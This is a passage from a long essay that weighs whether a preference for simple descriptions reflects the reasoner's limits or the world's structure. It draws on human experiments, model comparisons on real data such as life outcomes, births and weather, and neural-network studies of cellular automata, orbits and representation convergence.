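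The time limit lowered accuracy from 74% to 69%, and people failed to finish 46% of the timed rounds. The limit had no detectable effect on their preference for simpler sequences, but it reduced their use of the blocks they had learned, measured by how much better they did in the middle of a block than at its start. Describing a path in blocks takes fewer symbols than listing 32 moves, but recalling and applying the blocks seems to take longer than following the list, at least until people have practised them.

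On a simple version of the reasoner-side account, people should have relied more on simplicity when hurried, but they did not. Rubino and colleagues think the preference for simplicity survives when time is short because generating guesses this way takes little effort. People with a stronger preference also chose between blocks faster. Even without a time limit, nobody could easily keep track of all the possible paths, since 15 pairs of blocks and 2^8 orders give nearly 4,000. But if an unchanged preference and a stronger one both count as evidence for limits, the time limit cannot test the reasoner-side account.

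A second experiment, with 59 people, used the same mazes without mentioning the blocks, and the preference appeared again. For the third, with 60 people, Rubino and colleagues generated paths that had no blocks but kept the same frequencies of moves and of pairs of successive moves. People still favoured moves that made the path simpler. This preference weakened during each maze, as they discovered that it did not help, but it did not fade from one maze to the next. It had no measurable effect on accuracy, so the experiment shows that the preference persists without a reward but does not show whether it would persist despite a penalty.

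In the second and third experiments, people who happened to encounter simpler paths in the first half showed a stronger preference for simplicity in the second half. Some of the preference therefore reflects people's experience of the environment in which they were guessing.

### Leaving obstacles off the map

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) examined which obstacles people take into account when planning a route through a maze. Participants had to move a dot to a goal through a maze with several obstacles. They could see everything they needed, unlike participants in the experiments above, who had to guess something hidden.

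Their model assigns each simplified map c the value

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for someone who believes the map, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles on the map. Each step to the goal costs one point. An obstacle that would cost a planner three extra steps if ignored is worth including, while one that blocks no sensible route is not.

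In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of those the model included. In specially designed mazes, people were also better at recalling obstacles that mattered for planning, even when these were far from the best path. Looking at the maze or moving through it could not fully explain these results. The model still improved predictions after Ho and colleagues controlled for the answers of people who saw the same patterns without planning a route, and of others who followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and they tended to uncover those the model included.

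These results fit the joint account, since the best map depends on both the layout of the maze and the effort of thinking about an obstacle. But the experiments did not vary that effort, and Ho and colleagues leave open how the time and computation required affect the choice of map, and how people find a good one. To calculate the model's predictions, they worked out a plan for every subset of obstacles, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles. A person who did the same would work much harder than someone who planned with the full map, so if the theory is right, people must have an easier way of telling what they can ignore. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which builds on this model, notes that earlier tests used only simple grid-like tasks.

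The details people leave out also depend on what they need to decide. A model of cancer could record only whether a person smokes, or it could record how many cigarettes they smoke a day. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo found in six studies with 2,364 participants that people generally favour more compressed models, but are much less willing to lose detail that would affect a decision they expect to make. An agent with unlimited computing power would still have decisions to make, so this sensitivity to upcoming decisions need not come from limited computing power.

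### Short or easy

Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, propose that a single principle explains much of human perception, learning and reasoning. The mind looks for the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. They trace the idea to Mach and argue both that minds should work this way and that they do. For example, people see a certain flat arrangement of lines as a wire cube because the cube is simpler than an irregular figure that would look the same. People also detect items more easily among noise when the items have simple descriptions. The length of the shortest formula for a concept such as "A and (B or C)" closely predicts how quickly people learn the concept.

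*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that people favour what is easy to process, which often has little to do with formal simplicity. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, even though making the symmetrical figure requires flipping the copied shape as well as moving it. Adults learn patterns of repeated vowels easily but often fail to learn the same patterns in consonants. They also fail to learn the pattern "noun, noun, verb", though seven-month-old babies can learn a pattern of the same form in syllables. The length of a rule cannot explain why it is easy to learn in one setting and hard in another.

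Endress also objects that Chater and Vitányi rely on the invariance theorem, which does not settle which of two short patterns is simpler. A program that multiplies is longer than one that adds if the language has only addition, but they can be equally long if it has both operations. Psychologists therefore need to know the mind's basic operations before they can predict what people will find simple.

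Chater and Vitányi accept much of this. They say that precise predictions require assumptions about how the mind represents things, and that people may fail to find the simplest pattern. They could explain symmetry by supposing that the visual system has a built-in operation for detecting mirror images, which would make symmetrical figures short to describe in the mind's language. To avoid inventing a suitable operation after every experiment, researchers would have to work out the operations from one set of tasks and use them to predict the results of another.

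The maze experiments favour Endress on one point, since a count of easily noticed fragments predicted people's choices better than the shortest expression did. His explanation of Lombrozo's results is less convincing. He suggests that a single disease lets people remember two symptoms as one unit, which makes the explanation easier to handle. But most students chose the complex explanation when they knew how many aliens had both of the other diseases, even though a single disease would have had the same advantage there. The effort of combining probabilities seems to matter more than the effort of remembering symptoms. A more direct test would be to ask people to diagnose aliens while holding a string of digits in memory.

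### Past limits and artificial worlds

A preference can outlast the conditions that produced it. Endress cites experiments in which animals readily learned to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but had great difficulty associating a taste with pain. Further studies suggest that this tendency is not learned. It makes sense in nature, where food causes sickness more often than pain, but it persists in a laboratory where the experimenter has arranged the opposite. People whose ancestors had to decide quickly, or who have spent their own lives doing so, may likewise go on favouring simple patterns when they have plenty of time. Teaching could also preserve the preference. Endress suggests that experts prefer theories they find easy to process and pass these on to their students.

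The preference for simple explanations did not change under Rubino and colleagues' time limit, but it could still have originated in limited computing and persisted after the time available changed. If simple explanations were usually right in the environments where people evolved or grew up, the preference could also have originated there and persisted in experiments where they are wrong. An experiment that changes only the present task cannot distinguish between these two origins.

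None of these experiments could show whether the world is simple, because the researchers decided how simple each artificial world would be. Lombrozo chose how many aliens had each disease, and Rubino and colleagues chose whether the paths had blocks. When a preference for simplicity misled participants, it misled them only about Zorg or a maze. Testing whether the same preference would lead to good predictions of illness, crime or house prices requires data from the real world.

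## Simple and complex models compared on real data

If simple descriptions reflect only the limits of reasoners, complex models should predict real data better whenever a computer can run them, and their lead should grow as computers get faster. We can test this with computers because they can run models far too complicated for a person to work through. But better predictions from simple models would not be enough to show that the world has a simple structure, because simple models can also predict better when data are scarce or when the outcome depends heavily on chance.

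### Rules that ignore information

"Take-the-best" is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks one cue at a time, for example whether a city has a football team in the top league, and stops at the first cue on which the cities differ. It checks the cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue gives the right answer when it gives one. "Tallying" instead counts how many cues favour each city, giving every cue equal weight.

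*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports a comparison of these rules with multiple regression, which calculates a weight for every cue, on 20 real data sets. Regression fitted its training data best, but on new cases it was right about 68% of the time, against 69% for tallying and 71% for take-the-best. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, and the other two methods used 7.7. On city populations, regardless of the number of training examples, take-the-best also beat two decision-tree algorithms and a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case.

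A variant of take-the-best isolates the effect of extra calculation. It uses the same cues but recalculates their validities after choosing each cue, counting only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The variant fits the known cases better, but on city populations it predicted new cases worse than take-the-best did. The recalculated validities rest on fewer pairs, so they change more from one sample to the next. However, the variant predicted better than take-the-best in one of two artificial environments that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed.

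They conclude that in such cases minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if calculation were free. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, disagree. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where X holds the differences between the two objects on each cue and y records which object won. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the reasoner knows which way each cue points. As θ grows, all the weights then shrink towards zero but become more nearly equal to one another. Only their relative sizes affect a choice between two objects, so in the limit the method becomes tallying. Tallying therefore behaves like a reasoner so convinced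 that all cues matter equally that no data could change its mind. A similar construction produces take-the-best.

On all 20 data sets, intermediate values of θ, which reduce the influence of the data without eliminating it, gave the best predictions. Parpart and colleagues infer that the simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, and that throwing information away is rarely if ever the best policy. Their comparison slightly favors the intermediate models, because a reasoner has to choose θ before seeing the answers. But a reasoner can choose it by testing several values on held-back data, which a computer can do easily.

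The amount of data also matters. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100. All the comparisons involved the same 22 houses, so after 100 comparisons nearly every house in the test had also appeared in training, which may have helped regression. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) found a similar pattern across four data sets. A probabilistic version of the rule beat logistic regression on three of them, but on the largest, on cars' fuel consumption, it won only with the smallest training sample. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) builds simple rules into regression by penalising weights for departing from the rule's answer instead of from zero.

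These results count against the claim that simple rules always sacrifice accuracy for speed, but they don't show why people use such rules. Parpart and colleagues suggest that the intermediate models may be too demanding for a brain, in which case people would use simple rules as less demanding approximations.

### Predicting lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested complex models on a richer data set. Researchers had followed 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000 and recorded 12,942 variables about each family by the time the child was nine. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict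 the rest.

The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model with four predictors did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them helped little.

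Six outcomes might not be representative, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For the typical outcome, the model their procedure selected scored only 0.01 higher than a regression on a single variable. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06.

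Height at age 15 seemed to be an exception, but a regression with two variables predicted it as well as the model selected by the complex procedure. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the selected model. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to other children at age nine, the simple regression also reached 0.62.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain what computation could and could not improve. If X is everything recorded about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction, the average squared error splits into two parts:

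E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first part, irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. The second, learning error, is the gap between the prediction for a record and the true average outcome for people with that record, and it is the only part that faster computers can reduce.

Interviews with 40 of the families revealed many sources of irreducible error. One girl's father died after the last set of predictors had been collected, and her grades collapsed. The winning model predicted that one boy would average 3.15 out of 4, but he averaged 1.75 because for one term he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. Recording more about each family could reduce irreducible error, but it makes learning harder. A linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters,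 and the challenge provided data on only 2,121 children for learning them.

### Where complexity pays

Psychologists have long predicted choices between gambles with short formulas that multiply the value of each outcome by a weight that depends on its probability. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study in *Science* with nearly 10,000 gambling problems, whereas earlier data sets had a few hundred at most. They trained neural networks, each constrained to follow the assumptions of a family of theories. The more restricted networks predicted best when trained on little data, but with all the data the best was a network that could let the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. Peterson and colleagues then found a theory that came close to this network's accuracy and still fits on a page. It has two ways of valuing outcomes and two ways of weighting probabilities,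 and it mixes them differently depending on the problem.

The older theories are still useful alongside machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes a tournament on similar choices, in which one benchmark model, BEAST, used six psychological mechanisms and no statistical learning. The winning entry gave BEAST's predictions to a learning algorithm as an input. In later tests, this hybrid also beat neural networks trained on the thousands of problems in Peterson's data. The simple theory therefore added predictive information that the networks had not learned from those problems.

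Weather forecasting better fits the view that simple descriptions reflect the limits of reasoners. The equations for the movement of air fit on a page, but using them means dividing the atmosphere into cells and calculating each cell's state every few minutes of simulated time. As computers improved, forecasters used smaller cells and represented more processes, and these fuller descriptions improved their predictions. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in 2015 that useful forecasts had been reaching about one day further ahead every decade, thanks to better observations and methods as well as faster computers.

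Learned models have since become more accurate than the equations on many measures. Google DeepMind's GenCast (Price et al., *Nature*, 2025) was trained on 40 years of reconstructed weather. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. The European centre put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks.

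GenCast's description of the atmosphere is simpler than the conventional system's, because it moves forward 12 hours at a time and leaves out much of the detail that the conventional system calculates. But its rule for getting from one state to the next is more complex, with millions of learned parameters in place of a few equations. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. As with the catalogue of gliders in the Game of Life, using a longer rule reduces the amount of calculation needed. This is what the joint account predicts for a forecaster with limited computing power.

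Complex models also do better at predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2, a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of the field's main contest, far ahead of every other entrant. A protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape, so chance plays a much smaller role than it does in a child's life between the ages of nine and 15.

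### Noise and the number of good models

Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their co-workers think this difference in the role of chance explains when simple models can compete. They build on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often describe the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some class whose error on the data is close to that of the best model f*:

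L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ,

where L is the share of cases a model gets wrong and θ is the tolerance. If this set makes up a large fraction of the class, it is more likely to include a simple model.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noise enlarges this fraction. One way it can do so is by shrinking the gaps between models' error rates. Suppose a complex model wrongly predicts 10% of cases and a simple one 14%, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. The simple model falls outside the set. If chance events then reverse 20% of the outcomes, the complex model is wrong in 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26% of cases and the simple one in 28.4%. The gap is now 2.4 points, so the simple model is in the set. In general, reversing a fraction ρ of outcomes at random multiplies every such gap by 1 − 2ρ, regardless of the amount of data.

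Semenova and colleagues emphasise a second route, through how people choose models. Noise makes a model's score on a limited sample less reliable, so flexible models overfit more. Analysts who check their models on held-back data notice this and switch to a simpler class. As Semenova and colleagues added noise to four data sets, these checks favoured shallower decision trees, which use fewer questions to reach an answer. Simpler classes also contain a larger share of good models. Across 19 data sets, that share fell as the classes allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables.

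In another experiment, they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets and counted all the nearly optimal trees of limited depth. The number rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mainly on such experiments, without tight mathematical bounds. A large Rashomon set also may not contain a simple model, and a model in the set may be up to θ worse than the best one.

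If the proposal is right, whether a good simple model exists depends on the prediction problem. Even an unlimited reasoner with the same records would find that the simple model does nearly as well as a more complex one. But the problem depends partly on what researchers choose to record. A researcher who knew about the father's death or the basement would face less noise, and might benefit from a more complex model.

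### Separating noise, data and computation

A contest to predict births in the Netherlands comes closest to separating these effects. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams trained models on survey data from 987 people with known outcomes, while others used government register data from about four million people. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of actual parents whom a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect score is 1.

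| Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Training the best register model on 4 million people instead of a sample the size of the survey | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Replacing its decision trees with a transformer or a language model | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Using the best survey model instead of people's stated intentions alone | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model, retrained on cases that had both | 0.63 | 0.68 |

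More data improved the predictions, but only marginally beyond about 100,000 people. The more elaborate networks did not help. One survey question, about whether and when people intended to have children, predicted births better than most of the models teams submitted.

The register data also provide the clearest evidence for complexity in this contest, though the scores exaggerate the difference. A regression on a few facts such as age, partnership and number of children scored 0.19, and the best model scored three times as high. But the regression predicted a birth only when its estimated probability was above one half, which is rare for an event that happens to 15% of people, while several teams adjusted their threshold to maximise the score.

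To find out how much chance limits these predictions, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model given all three facts scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on the simulated equivalent of the register data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Biological chance therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing information, from other kinds of chance, or from patterns that no team found. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. This suggests that the registers lack the necessary information, but the models could also have the same flaw.

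The different subjects therefore support different accounts. Weather forecasting supports the reasoner-side account, because more computation has made fuller descriptions worth using. It also supports the joint account, because the best forecasting method depends on the computing power available. The contests with small data sets show that even a reasoner with ample computing power can need simple models when it lacks data. They also show that some simple rules suit their environments better than others. Life outcomes support the world-side account only modestly. Simple models compete with complex ones in predicting them, as that account predicts, but mostly because neither kind predicts well. The exceptions, such as height, involve a stable regularity that any reasoner could use.

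A low score also cannot prove that the data hold no further patterns, since limited reasoners can mistake a pattern for noise. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer networks pretrained on many other tables of data, and they call the performance of such networks on their 484 outcomes an open question. If these networks predict the same outcomes much better from the same records, then some of what now looks like chance in people's lives reflects the limits of earlier methods.

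## Experiments on neural networks

The records of children's lives and Dutch births contain an unknown mixture of pattern and chance, so a poor prediction has several possible causes. Researchers who train neural networks on artificial data know the rule that produced the data, and they can keep the data fixed while changing the network's size, its training time or the number of steps it takes to reach an answer. If reasoners settle on simple descriptions because they are limited, changing their limits should change the descriptions.

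### Three rules that fit in a sentence

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on three of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Given a row of 64 cells, each transformer had to predict the row 48 steps later. The transformers had between one and nine layers, which run one after another. In the table, epiplexity is the length of the best model found within the computing budget, and time-bounded entropy is what that model leaves unexplained.

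| Rule | Next colour of a cell | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's colour | Fast, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's colour, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is black | None | Almost none | Maximal |
| 54 | The opposite of its present colour if either neighbour is black, otherwise unchanged | Slow but continuing | High | Medium |

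Rule 15 is easy because the 48 reversals cancel out, leaving only a shift of 48 cells to the right. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found coarse-grainings for rules 15 and 54 but not for rule 30.

Finzi and colleagues estimate the length of a trained network's description by having a second network learn from examples that the first one generates. They count the bits needed to send each example to someone who already has the second network in its current state. An example takes almost no bits once the two networks make nearly the same predictions. A rougher estimate is the area between the curve of a network's errors during training and their final level. The area is small if the errors never fall or fall at once, and large if they fall slowly for a long time. The rough estimates are usually several times larger than the first kind but tend to rank datasets in the same order.

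The results for rule 30 depend on the type of reasoner. An ordinary program can apply the rule 48 times to 64 cells with 3,072 cell updates, which is less work than the smallest of these networks does. The formal definition of epiplexity allows any program, so the best model at this budget is the rule itself, which leaves nothing unexplained. The networks probably fail because they have at most nine layers to carry out 48 successive steps. When Finzi and colleagues used only four steps and 32 cells, a three-layer network learned rule 30 perfectly. A reasoner's limits therefore depend on how many operations it can perform in sequence as well as on the total number.

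In a variation on the four-step task, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The program that generated the data only had to run the rule and delete those cells, but the network had to work out what they could have been. The training it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and epiplexity rose too. The network eventually predicted as well as possible without seeing the hidden cells. A network can therefore need a longer description than the process that produced its data, as in the example of the detective novel.

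### When running the rule becomes affordable

Another experiment compared two ways of predicting the result of running rule 54 for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the row after every four steps, which split the task into 16 shorter predictions. Finzi and colleagues counted the extra rows in both the computing budget and the length of the description.

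At small budgets, the direct networks gave a shorter total description than the networks that worked in stages. As the budget grew, the direct networks' epiplexity rose, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to the networks learning more kinds of moving pattern and more of the ways these collide. Past a certain budget, the networks that worked in stages did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to run the rule. Networks with two, four or eight stages had no advantage over the direct ones, probably because each stage still covered at least eight steps of the rule.

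Epiplexity rose and fell in the same way in the invented figures for the Game of Life. The result supports the joint account, because the best description changed with the budget while the system stayed the same. However, the networks that worked in stages also trained on intermediate rows that the direct networks never saw, which may explain some of their advantage. The explanation in terms of moving patterns and the rule is also inferred from the length of the descriptions.

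Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare in natural data. A short program simulating the basic laws of physics might in principle reproduce these data, but they think no physically possible observer could run it. They use published measurements of how language models improve with size and training text to estimate how the epiplexity of text grows with the computing budget. While the budget is small, epiplexity grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.19, so a budget a million times larger would make the best model only about 14 times longer. For a fixed body of text, the growth eventually stops at a level that depends on the amount of text.

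The slow growth fits the reasoner-side account, but the eventual ceiling comes from the supply of data, which a faster computer does not increase.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

A network might also be biased towards simple descriptions before it has seen any data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this bias in networks that output yes or no for an input of seven bits. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 answers fully specifies a function from inputs to answers. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions.

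Mingard and colleagues set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. They measured a function's complexity K by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of answers. If the network had no preference, nearly all the functions would have been close to incompressible. Instead, the probability of a function f fell roughly as

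P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)),

so each additional bit of complexity halved it. Other measures of complexity give similar results.

To weaken the network's preference for simple functions, they drew the starting weights from a wider range, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 8. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than a coin toss on the test. The network with the stronger preference made far fewer mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

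Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start with a function at any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely as functions with a complexity of 20 bits. Many of these complex functions fit the training answers by accident.

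The same change made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and small photographs. When Mingard and colleagues gave some of the training digits wrong labels, which made the correct function more complex, the stronger preference for simple functions helped less.

### Whether a preference is a limit

Widening the range of the starting weights doesn't change any of the limits that the reasoner-side account relies on. The network still has the same number of weights, does the same amount of computation for each prediction, and can represent any of the 2^128 functions given suitable weights.

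Mingard and colleagues also tested the effect of an actual limit by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. A learner that picked at random among the remaining functions that fitted the data made fewer mistakes when the limit was lower, as long as the limit still allowed the correct function. The limit made little difference to the network with the strong preference for simple functions, unless it excluded the correct function, because that network already tended to avoid complex functions. A network can therefore favour simple functions without a shortage of capacity, much as Solomonoff's method gives more weight to short programs even though it assumes unlimited computing power.

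This built-in preference for simplicity is a property of the reasoner, but whether it helps depends on the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that it may improve predictions for structured data and will probably worsen them for more random data. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across many sciences reflects something deep about the structure of nature. That inference is weaker than it looks, because engineers have spent decades keeping the designs that worked and discarding the rest.

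Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found signs of this selection. They varied the activation function, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it favours simple functions. They used a search procedure to find the formula that predicted best on each dataset. For sorting images into categories, a search that started from ReLU ended with a smooth variant that engineers already use widely, and accuracy hardly changed.

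Other tasks favoured more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new formulas closed the gap. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, while similar images usually have the same label. Teney and colleagues also had networks predict a category's number as a quantity, instead of choosing among categories, using the same images. The best networks computed more complex functions than networks with ReLU did. Since the images had not changed, the best degree of simplicity must depend on the question as well as on the part of the world the data describe.

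### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that almost perfectly predicts data governed by a simple law contains that law in some form. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

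They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A network that used the law to predict positions should need few examples to get the forces right, but this one predicted them poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law that the network's predictions followed. The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

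The result counts against the idea that accurate prediction alone leads a reasoner to the shortest law. But the network hardly needed that law to predict its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, and a network could predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve.

Vafa and colleagues found another kind of shortcut in networks trained on records of Othello, a board game. About 90% of the moves these networks ranked highest were legal. When they trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The networks tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This coarse-graining suits the task of predicting the next move, but it is less useful for other questions, such as which player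 has more pieces on the board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces by changing how it received and used the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. Their network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, which it did imperfectly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

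With these two changes, a network that could look back over 100 past positions predicted orbits well but represented them as ellipses. Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When they limited the network to the two latest positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

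Two positions are enough because Newton's law needs only a planet's current position and velocity. If r_t is the position at step t, Δt the time between steps and a(r_t) the acceleration due to gravity, then for short steps

r_(t+1) ≈ 2r_t − r_(t−1) + a(r_t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the curve. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because small errors in single positions matter less when the network uses many positions.

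In this experiment, a tighter limit on memory produced the representation that physicists consider deeper, while a looser limit produced the one that predicted better. Both descriptions are simple and true of the simulated planets, so the world alone did not determine which one the network would use. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network representing forces would do better in situations unlike its training data, such as non-elliptical orbits, but the experiment did not test this. They also had to know what to look for, since the network did not produce an equation. Their solar systems were also simpler, with a single planet and a sun whose pull was always the same.

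### Whether larger networks converge

If simple descriptions reflect the structure of the world, reasoners built differently should arrive at the same variables. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks train on images and others on text.

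In one test, Huh and colleagues compared which items two networks treat as similar. For example, an image network might process 1,000 photographs and a language network their captions. For each photograph, the researcher lists the ten others that the image network represents most similarly, does the same for its caption with the language network, and counts the items that appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of them. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with image networks, though the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

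"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for all the tasks, and networks favour simple functions. The last reason weakens the case that simple descriptions reflect the structure of the world, because networks might agree partly because they share a built-in preference for simplicity.

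*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' width and depth even without real agreement. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair's best match is likely to be higher by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained.

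After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items. Networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging only on which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures that use neighbours and those that use the whole arrangement also differ in what they compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match among many layers can itself remove signs of overall convergence, and they consider the question of overall convergence open.

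Agreement about neighbours is therefore the firmest finding, but its cause is disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that networks may come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. It warns that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations.

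Shared data could produce much of the agreement between networks. Many language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and people chose what to photograph and mention in captions. Two networks might both represent wolves as similar to dogs because the animals are alike or because people write about them in similar ways. Design also affects what a network represents. When Liu and colleagues changed only how much of each orbit's past a network could use, its representation of the same orbits changed from ellipses to forces. Most large networks are transformers trained by similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the world than agreement among reasoners with little in common.

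Neural networks can be compared with brains, which are reasoners of a different design. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks both approach an ideal representation of reality, whatever makes networks more like one another should also make them more like brains. Such a result would be evidence against the view that networks resemble one another because they share a design. Shared data could still explain the resemblance, since human brains produced the text the networks learned from.

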